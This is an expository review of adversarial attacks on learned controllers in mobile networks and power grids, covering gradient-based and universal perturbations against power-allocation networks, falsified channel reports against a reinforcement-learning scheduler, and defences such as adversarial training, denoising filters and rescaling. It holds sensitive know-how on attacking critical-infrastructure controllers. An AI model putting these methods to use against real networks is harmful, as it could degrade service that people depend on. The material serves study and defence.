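# Adversarial robustness of learned control in critical networks, and what adversarial testing can add to a safety case

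## Learned control in networks, crafted inputs, and the dispute over assurance

Mobile networks, power grids and road systems need frequent control decisions, such as how much power a base station should send to each phone, which transmission lines should carry current, and how long a traffic light should stay green. Engineers have traditionally written rules for these decisions or computed them by optimisation, and they now also train models to make them. A *learned policy* is a trained model, usually a neural network, that maps observations of a network to control actions. Its *adversarial robustness* is the degree to which it keeps acting acceptably when somebody chooses its inputs, or the events around it, to make it fail. The subject draws on machine learning, where researchers found that tiny changes to an image can change a classifier's output, and on safety engineering, where engineers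 consider what evidence would justify putting a controller in charge of equipment that people depend on.

### Why operators want learned policies

A base station has a fixed amount of transmit power to divide among its users, a task called *power allocation*. Power sent to one phone is interference for the others, so the best share for each user depends on everyone else's share. *Unfolding WMMSE using Graph Neural Networks for Efficient Power Allocation* (2020) notes that many versions of the problem are non-convex and NP-hard. This means that a search that improves its answer step by step can stop at one that is only locally best, and that no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. Good approximations exist, and the usual benchmark is an iterative algorithm called WMMSE (weighted minimum mean square error). *A Homogeneous Graph Neural Network for Precoding and Power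 Allocation* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes WMMSE as too slow for real-time use, because it has to invert large matrices and iterate afresh whenever the number of users or antennas changes.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Optimize*, proposed getting round this by treating the slow algorithm as an unknown function from inputs to powers and training a neural network to imitate it. In simulation the network ran orders of magnitude faster. *Machine Learning in the Air* (2019) describes this approach as taking the complexity offline, because the operator runs the slow algorithm during training and each later decision needs only simple arithmetic. Speed matters even for easier versions of the problem. Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2022), in *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning*, work with an objective that conventional methods can solve in polynomial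 or quasi-polynomial time, but note that this can still be too long if the answer must arrive before the users have moved.

The *scheduler*, which decides which users the base station serves in each time slot, has even more options to choose from. With L users there are 2^L possible selections, or 2^(LB) if there are B blocks of spectrum to fill. Twenty users give about a million selections with one block and a 61-digit number with ten. The 5G standard allows roughly a millisecond to choose one. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Resource Scheduler for Massive MIMO Networks* (An, Segarra and colleagues, 2023) mentions a hand-designed method that meets this deadline on a powerful graphics processor, but only for 12 antennas and four users at a time. In simulations of networks small enough for the optimum to be computed, the paper's own learned scheduler came very close to the optimal one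 with less than a tenth of the computation.

Grid operators have a similar difficulty with switching. They can relieve an overloaded line by paying generators to change their output, or they can reroute the power by opening a line or by splitting a substation so that its lines no longer all meet at one point. Switching costs almost nothing, but there are many options. A substation with N connected elements has up to 2^N internal configurations, according to *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A toy grid of 14 substations has 405 switching actions, or 203 after Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) remove mirror-image duplicates in *Learning to Run Power Networks*. A grid of 36 substations has about 65,000, according to van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*. These counts are for a single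 five-minute step, and on the larger grid two steps in a row allow over four billion sequences.

Still, a computer can do a lot of calculation in five minutes, so the argument for learning is weaker here than in radio. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller with no learned rule. It shortlists actions by approximate calculation and simulates each a few minutes ahead. On a 118-node grid, it completed 189 of 208 test scenarios while a simulated opponent cut lines. A quirk of the benchmark gave it some help, because keeping one line in a region disconnected stops the opponent from starting an attack there. Zetto and colleagues, who favour learning, also conclude that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score) is not enough for this task without hand-written heuristics.

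Commercial use has begun in radio. BT has installed Ericsson software across the London network of its EE brand (Voice&Data, *BT and Ericsson deploy AI scheduler across EE's London network*). The software reads *channel state information* (CSI), measurements of how a radio signal changes between a user and a base station, and predicts the rate at which to send data. In November 2026, BT claimed 26% higher average download throughput without giving the underlying speeds (TelecomTalk, *How a Software Update Made EE's London 5G Downloads 26% Faster*). Ericsson (2026) describes the software as a neural network that runs on its radio hardware. It sets transmission rates but does not divide power or choose users, so its deployment does not show that operators already trust the closely related policies above. Around 15 Ericsson customers had live deployments or trials of AI in their radio networks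 by September 2026, according to Tomás (2026), in *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale*.

### The control loop

For a base station that divides power among its users, the *observation* is the policy's input, such as the users' positions or their CSI. The *action* is a list of powers, one per user, whose sum must stay within a limit. The *policy* is the function that maps observations to actions. Manoj and colleagues simulate four base stations with five users each and a limit of 500 milliwatts (mW) per station. Their neural network takes 40 numbers as input, two coordinates for each of the 20 users.

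A policy trained to imitate an algorithm needs only examples to copy. One trained by reinforcement learning needs a *reward*, a number that scores each step, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. Barker, Ebrahimi Dorcheh and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, give a worked case on a testbed for O-RAN, an open architecture in which third-party applications can control base stations. Their policy divides spectrum among three *network slices*, shares of radio resources reserved for one class of traffic each. It receives the type of each user, the data rate or queue length, and the loss of signal along the path. The reward is a weighted sum of three penalties, each between −1 and 0. For the slice that needs quick delivery, the penalty is

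(target delay − average delay) / target delay,

cut off at −1 and 0. With the testbed's target of 500 milliseconds, an average delay of 750 milliseconds scores −0.5, and anything at or below the target scores 0. A late packet costs points, then, but nothing in the formula forbids it.

The loop is *closed* when actions change later observations. If the base station gives more power to a distant user, that user's queue shortens, a neighbour's interference rises, and the next measurements reflect both. A bad action can therefore spoil the observations that the next action depends on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists further complications in practical loops: delayed and aggregated measurements, changing numbers of users, and several independent applications that act on the same resources.

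### Crafted inputs: a small example

A *crafted input*, also called an adversarial perturbation or adversarial example, is an input deliberately altered to make a learned policy act badly. If x is the true observation and η the alteration, the policy receives x + η. The *perturbation budget*, written ε, limits the alteration, most often by allowing no number in the input to change by more than ε. The attacker looks for an η within this budget that makes the policy's output fail in some defined way, even though its output for x was fine.

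A policy far simpler than a neural network already shows how this works. Suppose a base station serves two users and receives their reported distances in metres, x₁ and x₂. A linear policy sets the powers in milliwatts as

p₁ = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 20 and p₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + 278.

Each user's power rises with that user's own distance and falls with the other's. The total power in milliwatts is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 298, where x₁ and x₂ are the users' reported distances in metres, and the limit is 500 mW. With the users at 120 and 80 metres, the total is 498 mW, just under the limit. Suppose an attacker can change each report by up to half a metre. To push the total up, the attacker raises x₁, which has a positive weight, and lowers x₂, which has a negative weight.

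| Change to x₁ and x₂ (metres) | p₁ (mW) | p₂ (mW) | Total (mW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 260 | 238 | 498 |
| +0.5, −0.5 (worst direction) | 263.5 | 237 | 500.5 |
| +0.5, +0.5 | 260.5 | 238 | 498.5 |
| −0.5, −0.5 | 259.5 | 238 | 497.5 |
| −0.5, +0.5 | 256.5 | 239 | 495.5 |

All four changes are the same size, but only one breaks the limit. Choosing each sign at random would miss it three times out of four.

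The attacker's advantage is modest with two inputs but grows quickly as inputs are added. For a linear policy, the worst change moves the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, while a random choice of signs typically moves it by ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With 40 inputs, each with a weight of 1 mW per metre, and the same half-metre budget, the worst change adds 20 mW, while a random one typically shifts the total by about 3 mW. The chance that random signs match the worst combination is about one in a trillion. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for an attacker. Manoj and colleagues use random signs at the same magnitude as the baseline for their attacks. A neural network is roughly linear near any given input, so an attacker who can compute its local slopes can use them in place of the weights.

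The *attack success rate*, the share of tested inputs for which an attack causes the defined failure, depends on which inputs are tested. In this example, the worst change always adds 2.5 mW, so an observation is vulnerable exactly when its clean total is above 497.5 mW. A test on a busy evening, when many totals are close to the limit, would give a high rate, while a test of the same policy at four in the morning might give zero.

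### What the attacker can do

A *threat model* states what an attacker can do. For learned control, four questions cover most of it.

Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything, including the trained weights. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals. *Grey-box* attacks lie between the two; for example, the attacker may know the model's design but not its weights. Manoj and colleagues concede that white-box access may be unrealistic but defend it as a way to measure the worst case. Keeping a model's details secret protects it less than one might hope, because an attacker can train a substitute model on similar data and craft inputs against it that often make the real model fail too.

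Published attacks also tend to assume broad write access. In the two-user example, the attacker needed to alter both reports. An attacker who controls only the first user's phone can add at most 1.5 mW, which brings the total to 499.5 mW, and the attack fails. Taking control of a single phone, of the link that carries all the phones' reports, and of the computer that runs the policy are very different tasks.

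The size of the change matters because large changes look suspicious. Manoj and colleagues keep each forged coordinate within half a metre. They argue that the base station cannot notice such a change because satellite positioning is commonly off by a couple of metres. The base station might detect a larger change by comparing the report with an independent rough estimate of the phone's position. Setting a budget for the attack, meaning a limit on the size of the change, therefore means assuming that changes within it will go unnoticed, and that assumption deserves as much scrutiny as the attack itself. In the example, any budget above 0.4 metres is enough for an attacker who can change both reports, while the owner of the first phone alone would need more than two-thirds of a metre.

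Finally, attackers differ in how much time they have. Some get one chance, and others can keep trying. On the testbed of Barker and colleagues, measurements arrive every half second, so an attacker with lasting access gets 7,200 opportunities an hour. In the standard grid simulator, an overloaded line disconnects only after several steps of continuous overload, and a policy that errs once may recover before that happens. But the effect of a single error can outlast the attack. Under the rules used by Krame Kadurha and colleagues, a controller that has just reconfigured a substation cannot change it again for three steps, or 15 minutes.

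### Three routes to a bad action

These four questions do not specify how an attack reaches the policy. The simplest way is to forge a measurement. For example, a phone reports a false position, and the policy takes an action that would be correct if the phone were there. Acting "badly" has a clear meaning in this case, because we can compare the action with the one the policy would have taken on the true observation. Authentication and cross-checks between sensors are natural defences.

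An attacker can also create a real condition that accurate instruments then report. Switching on a radio transmitter near the base station creates real interference, and every phone in the area correctly reports a poor channel. Driving a few cars slowly through a junction creates a real queue. No check on the data will catch this, because the data are correct. The policy should respond to the changed conditions, so a different response is not in itself a failure. Its action should be compared with the best one available under those conditions.

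The third route is to disturb the *plant*, the physical system under control, for example by cutting a transmission line or disabling an antenna. The grid competitions that van der Sar and colleagues survey have included such an opponent since 2020. The version that Krame Kadurha and colleagues faced strikes each region about every 32 hours, for two hours on average, and is more likely to hit heavily loaded lines. The observations are again truthful, but the controller has less working equipment, and sometimes no sequence of actions would have saved the grid. The test therefore measures the policy and the network together, and separating their effects requires running a good conventional controller through the same events.

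Only the first route involves a crafted input in the strict sense. *Adversarial testing*, the deliberate search for inputs or event sequences that make a system fail, can cover all three routes.

### Kinds of failure, and what a safety case claims

The worst row of the table describes a base station that exceeds its limit by half a milliwatt. How much this matters depends on which of three things has happened. *Lost performance* means that the network does its job less well, for example with slower downloads or longer queues. A *broken constraint* means that an output or a state has crossed a stated limit, whether or not anybody is worse off. *Physical harm* means damage to people or equipment. On a power grid, a broken constraint can lead to physical harm. Van der Sar and colleagues describe how an overloaded line heats up, sags towards the ground and can damage cables and transformers;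 if it disconnects instead, its power shifts onto other lines, which may overload in turn and cause a cascading failure.

The same crafted input can cause different kinds of failure in different systems. If the base station scales every allocation down to 500 mW before it transmits, the input slightly reduces performance instead of breaking the power constraint. Lost performance may still be harmful. Barker and colleagues model the users of their low-delay slice as self-driving vehicles, for which a late message could matter a great deal.

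It also depends on whether the controller was meant to cope with the situation. The *operating envelope* is the range of loads, topologies, disturbances and other conditions for which a controller is meant to work. For the power-allocation network with 40 inputs, the envelope includes exactly five users in each of four cells, because the network has no inputs for a sixth. Most limits of an envelope are less obvious, and a policy will usually still return an answer beyond them, without any sign that it is outside the envelope.

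A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It might claim, for example, that with two users at 120 and 80 metres, no forgery of up to 0.3 metres per report can take the total above 500 mW. For the linear policy, simple arithmetic proves this, since the worst case is 498 + 0.3 × 5 = 499.5 mW. No such calculation is available for a large neural network across a whole operating envelope, so the engineer must decide what to accept instead.

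There are four competing views on that question. Some argue that the published attacks overstate the danger because they rely on knowledge and access that an attacker would not have in a real network. Others consider adversarial tests sound safety evidence. They argue that if capable people search hard for failures, fix what they find and then find no more, the result should count as evidence of safety, as it does elsewhere in engineering. A third group replies that an unsuccessful search may only mean that the searcher was weak. They require a *certified bound*, which is a mathematical guarantee on the policy's output or return for every input within a stated budget. A fourth group no longer tries to establish that the policy is trustworthy and proposes containing it with a *runtime monitor*, which watches the system in operation and hands over to a simpler, verified *fallback controller*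 when something looks wrong.

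## Attacks on learned power allocation

Engineers normally test a learned policy on inputs like those it will receive in use, perhaps with some random noise added, and count the failures. Work on power allocation gives strong evidence that such a test can miss most of the failures an attacker would find. Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation*, started with 500 sets of user positions for which a neural network of published design kept every base station within its power limit. When they shifted every user by 28 centimetres in a calculated direction, the network broke the limit in 90% of cases, compared with 8% for shifts of the same size in random directions.

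Earlier attacks in radio had mostly targeted classifiers, such as networks that recognise how a signal is modulated. Power allocation is a *regression* task, whose output is a list of numbers instead of a category. Manoj and colleagues published a defence and more attacks for the same system in 2022, and other groups have since studied forged channel measurements, attackers who know less, and a filter for suspicious inputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks based Spatial Resource Management* (2023) extends the work to devices that communicate directly with each other. The input there is a graph of links, which an attacker cannot shift by a few centimetres in the same way.

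### The network and its task

In the four-cell simulation introduced earlier, each base station has 100 antennas and stands at the centre of a square with sides of 250 metres. It serves five users with at most 500 mW. How well a signal gets through depends on the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), which for user k in cell j is

SINRⱼₖ = pⱼₖ aⱼₖ / (Σₗ Σᵢ pₗᵢ bₗᵢⱼₖ + σ²).

Here pⱼₖ is the power sent to the user and aⱼₖ is the average gain of the channel that carries it. The double sum adds up the interference from transmissions to every user i in every cell l, each weighted by its own gain b, and σ² is the noise. The task is to

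maximise Πⱼ Πₖ SINRⱼₖ, subject to Σₖ pⱼₖ ≤ 500 mW in every cell j.

Multiplying the ratios protects weak users, because a single SINR near zero pulls the whole product towards zero.

A conventional solver supplied the correct powers for 329,000 sets of positions, and a separate network for each cell learned to reproduce them. Each network receives the coordinates of all 20 users, including those in the other three cells. It returns five powers and an estimate of their sum, included to help it learn the power limit. But nothing enforces the limit, because the last layer is linear and can return any number.

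The optimal allocation also lies very close to the power limit. Raising every station's power by the same factor would raise signals and interference equally while the noise stayed the same, so every SINR would improve. At least one station must therefore use its full 500 mW at the optimum. A network that imitates these allocations with small errors can easily exceed the limit.

Manoj and colleagues tested two sizes of neural network, one with 6,981 adjustable parameters and one with 202,373, which its designers had introduced for greater accuracy. They also tested two kinds of *precoding*, the way a station combines its antennas to steer signals. Maximal-ratio (MR) precoding makes each signal as strong as possible at its intended user. Multicell minimum mean square error (M-MMSE) precoding also accounts for interference.

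### How the attacks find a direction

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the category changes. A list of powers has no categories, so the attacker has to decide what counts as a failure. Manoj and colleagues chose a total above the limit. If T(x) is the sum of the five powers that a cell's network returns for positions x, the attacker looks for a change η such that

T(x + η) > 500 mW, with |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for each of the 40 coordinates.

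This choice makes the attack simple to compute, because the attacker can push T upwards without knowing the correct powers. The *fast gradient sign method* does it in a single step:

η = ε · sign(∇T(x)).

The gradient ∇T(x) is a list of 40 slopes, one for each coordinate, giving how fast the total rises as that coordinate increases. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute all 40 in one backward pass. The attacker then shifts each coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the total. With ε = 0.2 metres, each user's position shifts 20 centimetres along both axes, or 28 centimetres diagonally.

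For the linear policy with two users, this rule finds the worst change exactly. A neural network's slopes vary with its input, so one long step can overshoot. Suppose only one coordinate can change, by up to 20 centimetres either way, and a change of u centimetres makes the total 498 + 0.6u − 0.03u² milliwatts. The slope at u = 0 is positive, so the one-step attack jumps to u = 20, where the total is back at 498 mW. An attacker who moves one centimetre at a time and recomputes the slope after each step stops at u = 10, where the total is 501 mW.

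*Projected gradient descent* works in this second way. It repeats

x_new = clip(x_old + α · sign(∇T(x_old))),

where α is a small step and the clip operation pulls back any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its true value. Manoj and colleagues used 40 steps of one centimetre. They also tried a version with momentum, which blends in the slopes from earlier steps, but the projected attack was the most successful of the three against a known network.

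### What the attacks achieved

The table below gives the main results of the 2022 paper by Manoj and colleagues. Each percentage is a share of 2,000 outcomes, from 500 inputs in four cells. The last column covers the defence discussed later.

| Network and precoding | Displacement | Random changes | Projected attack | Iterative attacks after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, M-MMSE | 28 cm | under 5% | 58% | at most 13% |
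| Large, M-MMSE | 28 cm | 18% | 91% | 20–25% |
| Small, MR | 42 cm | under 2% | 48% | under 1.5% |
| Large, MR | 42 cm | 15% | 96% | 12–18% |

In the first row, random changes caused failures in fewer than one case in 20, while an attacker with the same budget could cause them in more than half. This is a strong argument for testing with a deliberate search for harmful changes.

Both papers' summaries give lower maximum failure rates than their results. The 2021 abstract gives 86% when the results reach 90%, and the 2022 introduction gives 85% when the results reach 96%. Neither paper explains the difference. The 96% comes from a larger displacement, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because the large network already fails in 91% of cases at 28 centimetres. The 85% may have been carried over from the 2021 results, where it appears twice for other combinations of network, precoding and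 budget.

Success rates for identical settings also differ between the two papers. Against the small network with M-MMSE precoding, the projected attack succeeded in 63% of cases in the 2021 paper and 58% in the 2022 paper. For the large network, the success rate of random changes rose from 8% to 18%. A rate measured on 500 inputs would rarely more than double by chance, so the trained networks or the test inputs probably differed. Both papers show a wide gap between crafted and random changes, but the exact percentages are specific to particular trained networks.

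There are also reasons to think that ordinary testing could have caught the problem. Manoj and colleagues used only test inputs that gave an acceptable total before the attack. This is sensible for measuring an attack, but it means their results can't show how often the networks fail on unaltered inputs. Sahay, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO*, trained their own networks on the same public data and did not filter the inputs in this way. Depending on the network and precoding, between 4.63% and 9.15% of totals exceeded the limit without an attack. An ordinary test would have caught those failures, and an engineer who saw 18% of slightly noisy inputs fail would have had another reason to reject the large network.

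The random changes were also small compared with ordinary satellite positioning errors, which Manoj and colleagues rely on to hide the forgeries. In normal use, the network would receive positions with errors several times larger than the forged shifts. For a linear policy with 40 equal weights, random errors of about 1.3 metres per coordinate typically change the output as much as a crafted change of 20 centimetres. These networks are not linear, so the comparison is rough, but a test with realistic noise might well have revealed the weakness without an attacker.

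Much of the vulnerability probably arises because the correct answer is already close to the limit. Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation*, point out that the networks imitate the solver better with M-MMSE precoding, so their total power is closer to the 500 mW limit and easier to push over it. The success rate therefore partly measures how close the network's output was to the limit before the attack, and it counts an excess of 0.01 mW the same as an excess of 100 mW.

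Manoj and colleagues conclude that networks with more parameters are more vulnerable, but they base this on only two networks, too few to establish a trend. In the related field of detecting people's activities from Wi-Fi signals, *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) reports that simple networks often withstand attacks better than deep ones, though robustness does not consistently rise or fall with size.

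### Attackers who know less

The attacks in the table assume that the attacker has the network's weights. An attacker without them can craft the changes on a substitute network, or *surrogate*. Manoj and colleagues tried this with their two networks, using each as a surrogate for the other.

Success depended heavily on which network was attacked. In the 2022 paper, changes crafted on the small network and applied to the large one, with MR precoding and a displacement of 42 centimetres, succeeded in about 45% of cases, against under 15% for random changes. With M-MMSE precoding, the rate was 20–30%. In the opposite direction, it stayed below 10%, and crafted changes did little better than random ones. Manoj and colleagues' 2021 results showed a lower success rate with M-MMSE precoding. At 42 centimetres, the projected attack and random changes each succeeded in 11% of cases. Knowledge of the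 weights thus accounts for much, but not all, of the success in the table.

Even these attackers had considerable help, since they trained their surrogate on the same 329,000 examples as the victim and knew where every user was. According to Millán Santos and colleagues, an attacker who listens to unencrypted broadcasts can get only a rough location for each user. Getting a precise one requires impersonating parts of the network so that phones report their positions or signal strengths, which the researchers judge too complicated for this purpose.

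They therefore looked for a *universal perturbation*, one fixed set of shifts that works for most positions. Their more successful method computes the slopes of the total for each of 1,500 random training examples. It then uses principal component analysis to find the direction that these lists of slopes have most in common, and shifts each coordinate by ε according to the sign of its entry in that direction. The computation took about six minutes per cell, and the attacker can reuse the result as the users move. With budgets of up to a metre per coordinate, the success rate against the small network reached 60% when the attacker knew its weights and 40% when the attacker used the large network as a surrogate.

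An attacker with a universal perturbation no longer needs to read the users' positions but still has to change them. The method shifts all 40 coordinates, each in a prescribed direction. Manoj and colleagues suggest that an attacker might do this by broadcasting false satellite signals near the users. Producing 20 different shifts, each accurate to a few centimetres, would be much harder than just disrupting the phones' positioning, and none of these simulations models it.

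### Adversarial training and filtering

*Adversarial training* means training a model on inputs crafted to defeat it. Manoj and colleagues trained a network normally, then used the projected attack to craft a harmful version of every training input. They trained a new network to output the correct powers for the crafted positions and stopped when its performance on separate crafted examples no longer improved.

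This helped a great deal, as the last column of the table shows. At 28 centimetres with M-MMSE precoding, the highest success rate against the large network fell from 91% to 25%. Random changes no longer caused any failures, and in these simulations the network did no worse on unaltered inputs. The improvement under random noise may be the most useful result for an operator, because positioning errors are certain to occur even if nobody attacks the network. But attacks still made the network exceed its limit in up to a quarter of cases, so these results could not support a claim that it stays within that limit.

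Sahay and colleagues keep the power-allocation network unchanged and place a *denoising autoencoder* in front of it. This second neural network compresses the coordinates and rebuilds them, learning to turn crafted positions back into the true ones and to leave true positions as they are. In their main example, the projected attack raised the share of totals above the limit from 9.15% to 99.27%, and the autoencoder reduced it to 24.01%. The autoencoder also outperformed adversarial training.

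The attack in that example is far larger than those of Manoj and colleagues. By Sahay and colleagues' conversion, it shifts a user's apparent position by up to about 100 metres in a cell 250 metres wide. A rough independent estimate of the phone's location should reveal such a large forgery. The result therefore cannot show which defence is better against shifts of a few centimetres.

With M-MMSE precoding, the filter raised the failure rate on unaltered inputs from 5.31% to 14.57% for one network and from 9.15% to 20.64% for the other. By these figures, the filter reduces the second network's total failures only if an attacker tampers with more than about 13% of inputs. With MR precoding, the filter lowered the failure rate on unaltered inputs from 4.63% to 0.67% for the first network and from 5.97% to 2.69% for the second, so there is no such trade-off.

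The filter can have a low failure rate without recovering the users' true positions. It compresses the coordinates of 20 users into 16 numbers and has only linear layers, so it probably discards real information along with the forgery. A filter that replaced every input with one typical arrangement of users could pass the same test perfectly and still lead to poor power allocation.

Sahay and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know about the filter. They acknowledge that such filters have failed in image recognition, but argue that an attacker would rarely know every processing step inside a base station. Manoj and colleagues preferred adversarial training because researchers had defeated such filters elsewhere. *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing* (2025), on finding the direction of radio signals, describes both defences as heuristics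 that weaken once the changes exceed those used in training.

### Can the base station simply rescale the powers?

The success rates so far measure how often the total power exceeds 500 mW, which one line of code can prevent. If the total is too high, the base station multiplies each power by 500 and divides by the total. In the two-user example, the worst forgery produced powers of 263.5 and 237 mW. Rescaling reduces these to about 263.2 and 236.8 mW, which add up to 500 mW, so the attack achieves almost nothing.

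Manoj and colleagues make two objections to this remedy in the 2022 paper. The first is that it works only for this problem, whereas adversarial training is a general method, but that matters little to an operator who has this problem. The second is that rescaling only partly repairs the damage. To show this, they gave the attacker the different aim of reducing the total power, which roughly minimises the sum of the users' *spectral efficiencies* (data rates per hertz of bandwidth).

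One test used the small network with MR precoding and shifts of up to half a metre per coordinate. Without an attack, the summed spectral efficiency was at least 50 bit/s/Hz half the time. The one-step attack cut this to 20% of the time, and the projected attack to 18%. The median fell by about 5 bit/s/Hz, which over the simulated 20 MHz bandwidth is a drop from about 1,000 to 900 megabits per second, shared among all users.

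This loss is for a network with no protection. Manoj and colleagues tested a rule that rescales the powers, up or down, to restore the correct total. Here it scales them up, because the attack keeps the total under the limit. A rule that only scaled excessive totals down would not help. Rescaling recovered part of the loss, since it corrects the total but not a poor division among the users. Combining it with adversarial training reduced the loss to about 1 bit/s/Hz, or 20 megabits per second, but they report this figure only for the weaker, one-step attack.

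Later researchers have accepted that the power limit is the wrong target for an attack. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Learning Based Power Control in Wireless Communications*, built the limit into the network. Its final layer, a softmax, produces shares that always add up to one, and the base station multiplies them by the available power. The network divides power among three users over several narrow frequency bands to maximise the lowest data rate among them. With four bands and no attack, it achieved 94.45% of the rate that a conventional solver reached. Forged channel gains lowered this to about 88%, even when the attacker's estimates of the gains were off by up to 5%.

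The attacker in that study needs less access. It could be a single phone that reports false channel gains, or a transmitter that interferes with the *pilot signals* used to measure the channel. With ten bands, attacking one well-chosen user did as much damage as attacking all three. However, some of the loss comes from how the base station sets the data rate, not from the learned policy. The base station also uses the false gains to choose this rate, and if the rate exceeds what the real channel can carry, the user receives nothing. A conventional power-allocation algorithm would have the same problem.

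*Practical Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Driven Power Allocation in a Distributed MIMO Network*, by Tuna, Kadan and Karaçay of Ericsson Research (2023), compares the effect of attacks on a neural network and a conventional method. They attack the users' spectral efficiency because, they note, normalising the powers would easily stop an attack on the power limit. In their system, 16 separate antennas serve four users, and the neural network takes the strength of each channel as input. Crafted changes of up to 8 decibels did far more damage than random noise, and changes crafted on a surrogate were almost as effective as those crafted on the real neural network. The same changes also degraded the analytical solution, which uses no neural network. Sahay and colleagues had argued that conventional optimisation is not specifically exposed to adversarial attacks because it has no model from which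 an attacker could compute slopes. The Ericsson result suggests that an attacker can compute the slopes on a neural network and still harm the conventional method.

The meaning of such a result depends on the size of the change to the input. Eight decibels is a factor of more than six in signal strength, so the forged input describes a different radio environment, for which a different allocation would be correct. Any controller that relies on that input will do badly, however good its allocation method is. But when a user moves 28 centimetres, the correct allocation should hardly change, so a large change in the output would be the network's own error.

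This difference may also explain a disagreement about adversarial training. Manoj and colleagues saw no loss of performance on unaltered inputs, while Tuna and colleagues reject the method because they expect such a loss. A network can learn to give the same answer for positions a few centimetres apart with little loss of performance, but to give the same answer for channels that differ by a factor of six, it must ignore much of the information it needs.

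The evidence supports a milder description than "collapse", the term Manoj and colleagues use for a system whose total power exceeds the limit. If a base station passes the network's output straight to the transmitter, the allocation can break the power constraint, but rescaling the output or adding a softmax layer prevents this. The remaining harm is lost performance, about a tenth of total capacity in the undefended case of Manoj and colleagues and around 7% of the worst-served user's rate in that of Kim and colleagues. None of these simulations shows damage to equipment or people. They also score each allocation separately, so they cannot show whether losses build up when one bad decision affects the next, as it can in a scheduler with queues.

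## Attacks on learned radio schedulers and slice controllers

A scheduler chooses again every millisecond or so, and each choice affects the next one. Many schedulers keep a record of how much each user has received, so that they can favour users who have received little. Under *proportional fairness*, a common rule of this kind, the base station serves the set of users with the highest total of

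rₗ / Rₗ,

where rₗ is the rate that user l would get in this slot and Rₗ is that user's average rate so far. If the base station passes over a user, the user's average falls and the score rises until the user's turn comes.

This memory offers some protection, because a victim who loses one slot to a false report gets a better score in the next, so the attacker has to keep attacking to keep the victim out. But an attacker can also exploit the memory. A false report can change the record that later decisions depend on, and a user who falsely appears starved can take priority over users who really are. If the controller keeps learning while in use, an attack can also train it to behave badly even after the attack stops.

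### One false report for a whole attack

Le, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *FGGM*, attacked the learned scheduler of An and colleagues, which had come close to the optimum in small simulated networks. They simulated a single base station with either four antennas and eight users or 16 antennas and 16 users. The base station serves up to four users per slot, so there are 162 possible selections of users in the smaller setup and 2,516 in the larger.

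The policy was trained with *soft actor-critic*, a form of reinforcement learning that uses two neural networks, an actor and a critic. For each user, the networks receive the CSI, the average rate so far, and the rate available now as a share of what the user would get alone. The actor outputs a point in a space where each possible selection of users is also a point. The critic estimates the long-run reward of the 20 selections nearest to the actor's output, and the base station uses the one with the highest estimate. The reward in each slot is the proportional-fairness score, which is the sum of rₗ / Rₗ over the users served.

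The attackers are ordinary users of the cell, and one of them has a copy of the trained policy. They can falsify their own channel state information (CSI) by reporting false values or by distorting the reference signals the base station uses to measure the channel. But they cannot read the victims' CSI, because when users send data to the base station, it measures each channel at its own antennas, and an eavesdropper elsewhere receives the same signal over a different channel.

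Reinforcement learning usually works on rescaled observations, so the attackers' copy of the policy includes the mean and standard deviation of each input during training. The attackers use these statistics to bound the victims' inputs, assuming that every input lies within a certain number of standard deviations of its mean (1.5 in the main experiments). If the inputs followed a normal distribution, each would fall outside that range about 13% of the time, so the attack is not guaranteed to work in every slot.

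An attacker may need to know only the range of the victim's channel quality. Suppose the critic scores a selection that includes the victim as 4 + 2v − 3a, where v is the victim's channel quality and a is the quality the attacker reports. The attacker knows only that v lies between 1 and 3, and can report any a from 0 to 2. The score can't exceed 10 − 3a, so the best false report is a = 2, which keeps the score at or below 4 for every possible v. If some selection without the victim scores more than 4, the base station never serves the victim, and the attacker can send the same report in every slot.

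A neural network's highest and lowest possible scores have to be approximated, because its hidden units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Le and colleagues use a technique from neural network verification that bounds each hidden unit's output between straight lines and carries those lines through the layers. Before the attack begins, the attackers use gradient descent once to adjust their own false CSI, lowering the highest possible score of every selection that includes a victim. The bounds become looser as the assumed range of the victims' inputs widens, and the method clearly outperformed the closest alternative only for ranges of up to 1.5 standard deviations. That alternative, a version of projected gradient descent, optimizes the false CSI against 100 random guesses at the victims' inputs.

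With eight users, four of them attackers, the data rate of the worst-served victim fell by 70%, from 88.5 to 26.6 MB/s. (The unit is probably megabits, not megabytes, given the 20 MHz channel.) The sampling method reduced the rate to about 52 MB/s. With 16 users, half of them attackers, the loss was 46%. The 9.5% figure for a single attacker has a different baseline, because it measures the extra loss compared with an attacker who sends random CSI. A single attacker among 16 users gives the scheduler few alternatives to serving victims, since only one of the 2,516 selections leaves out every victim.

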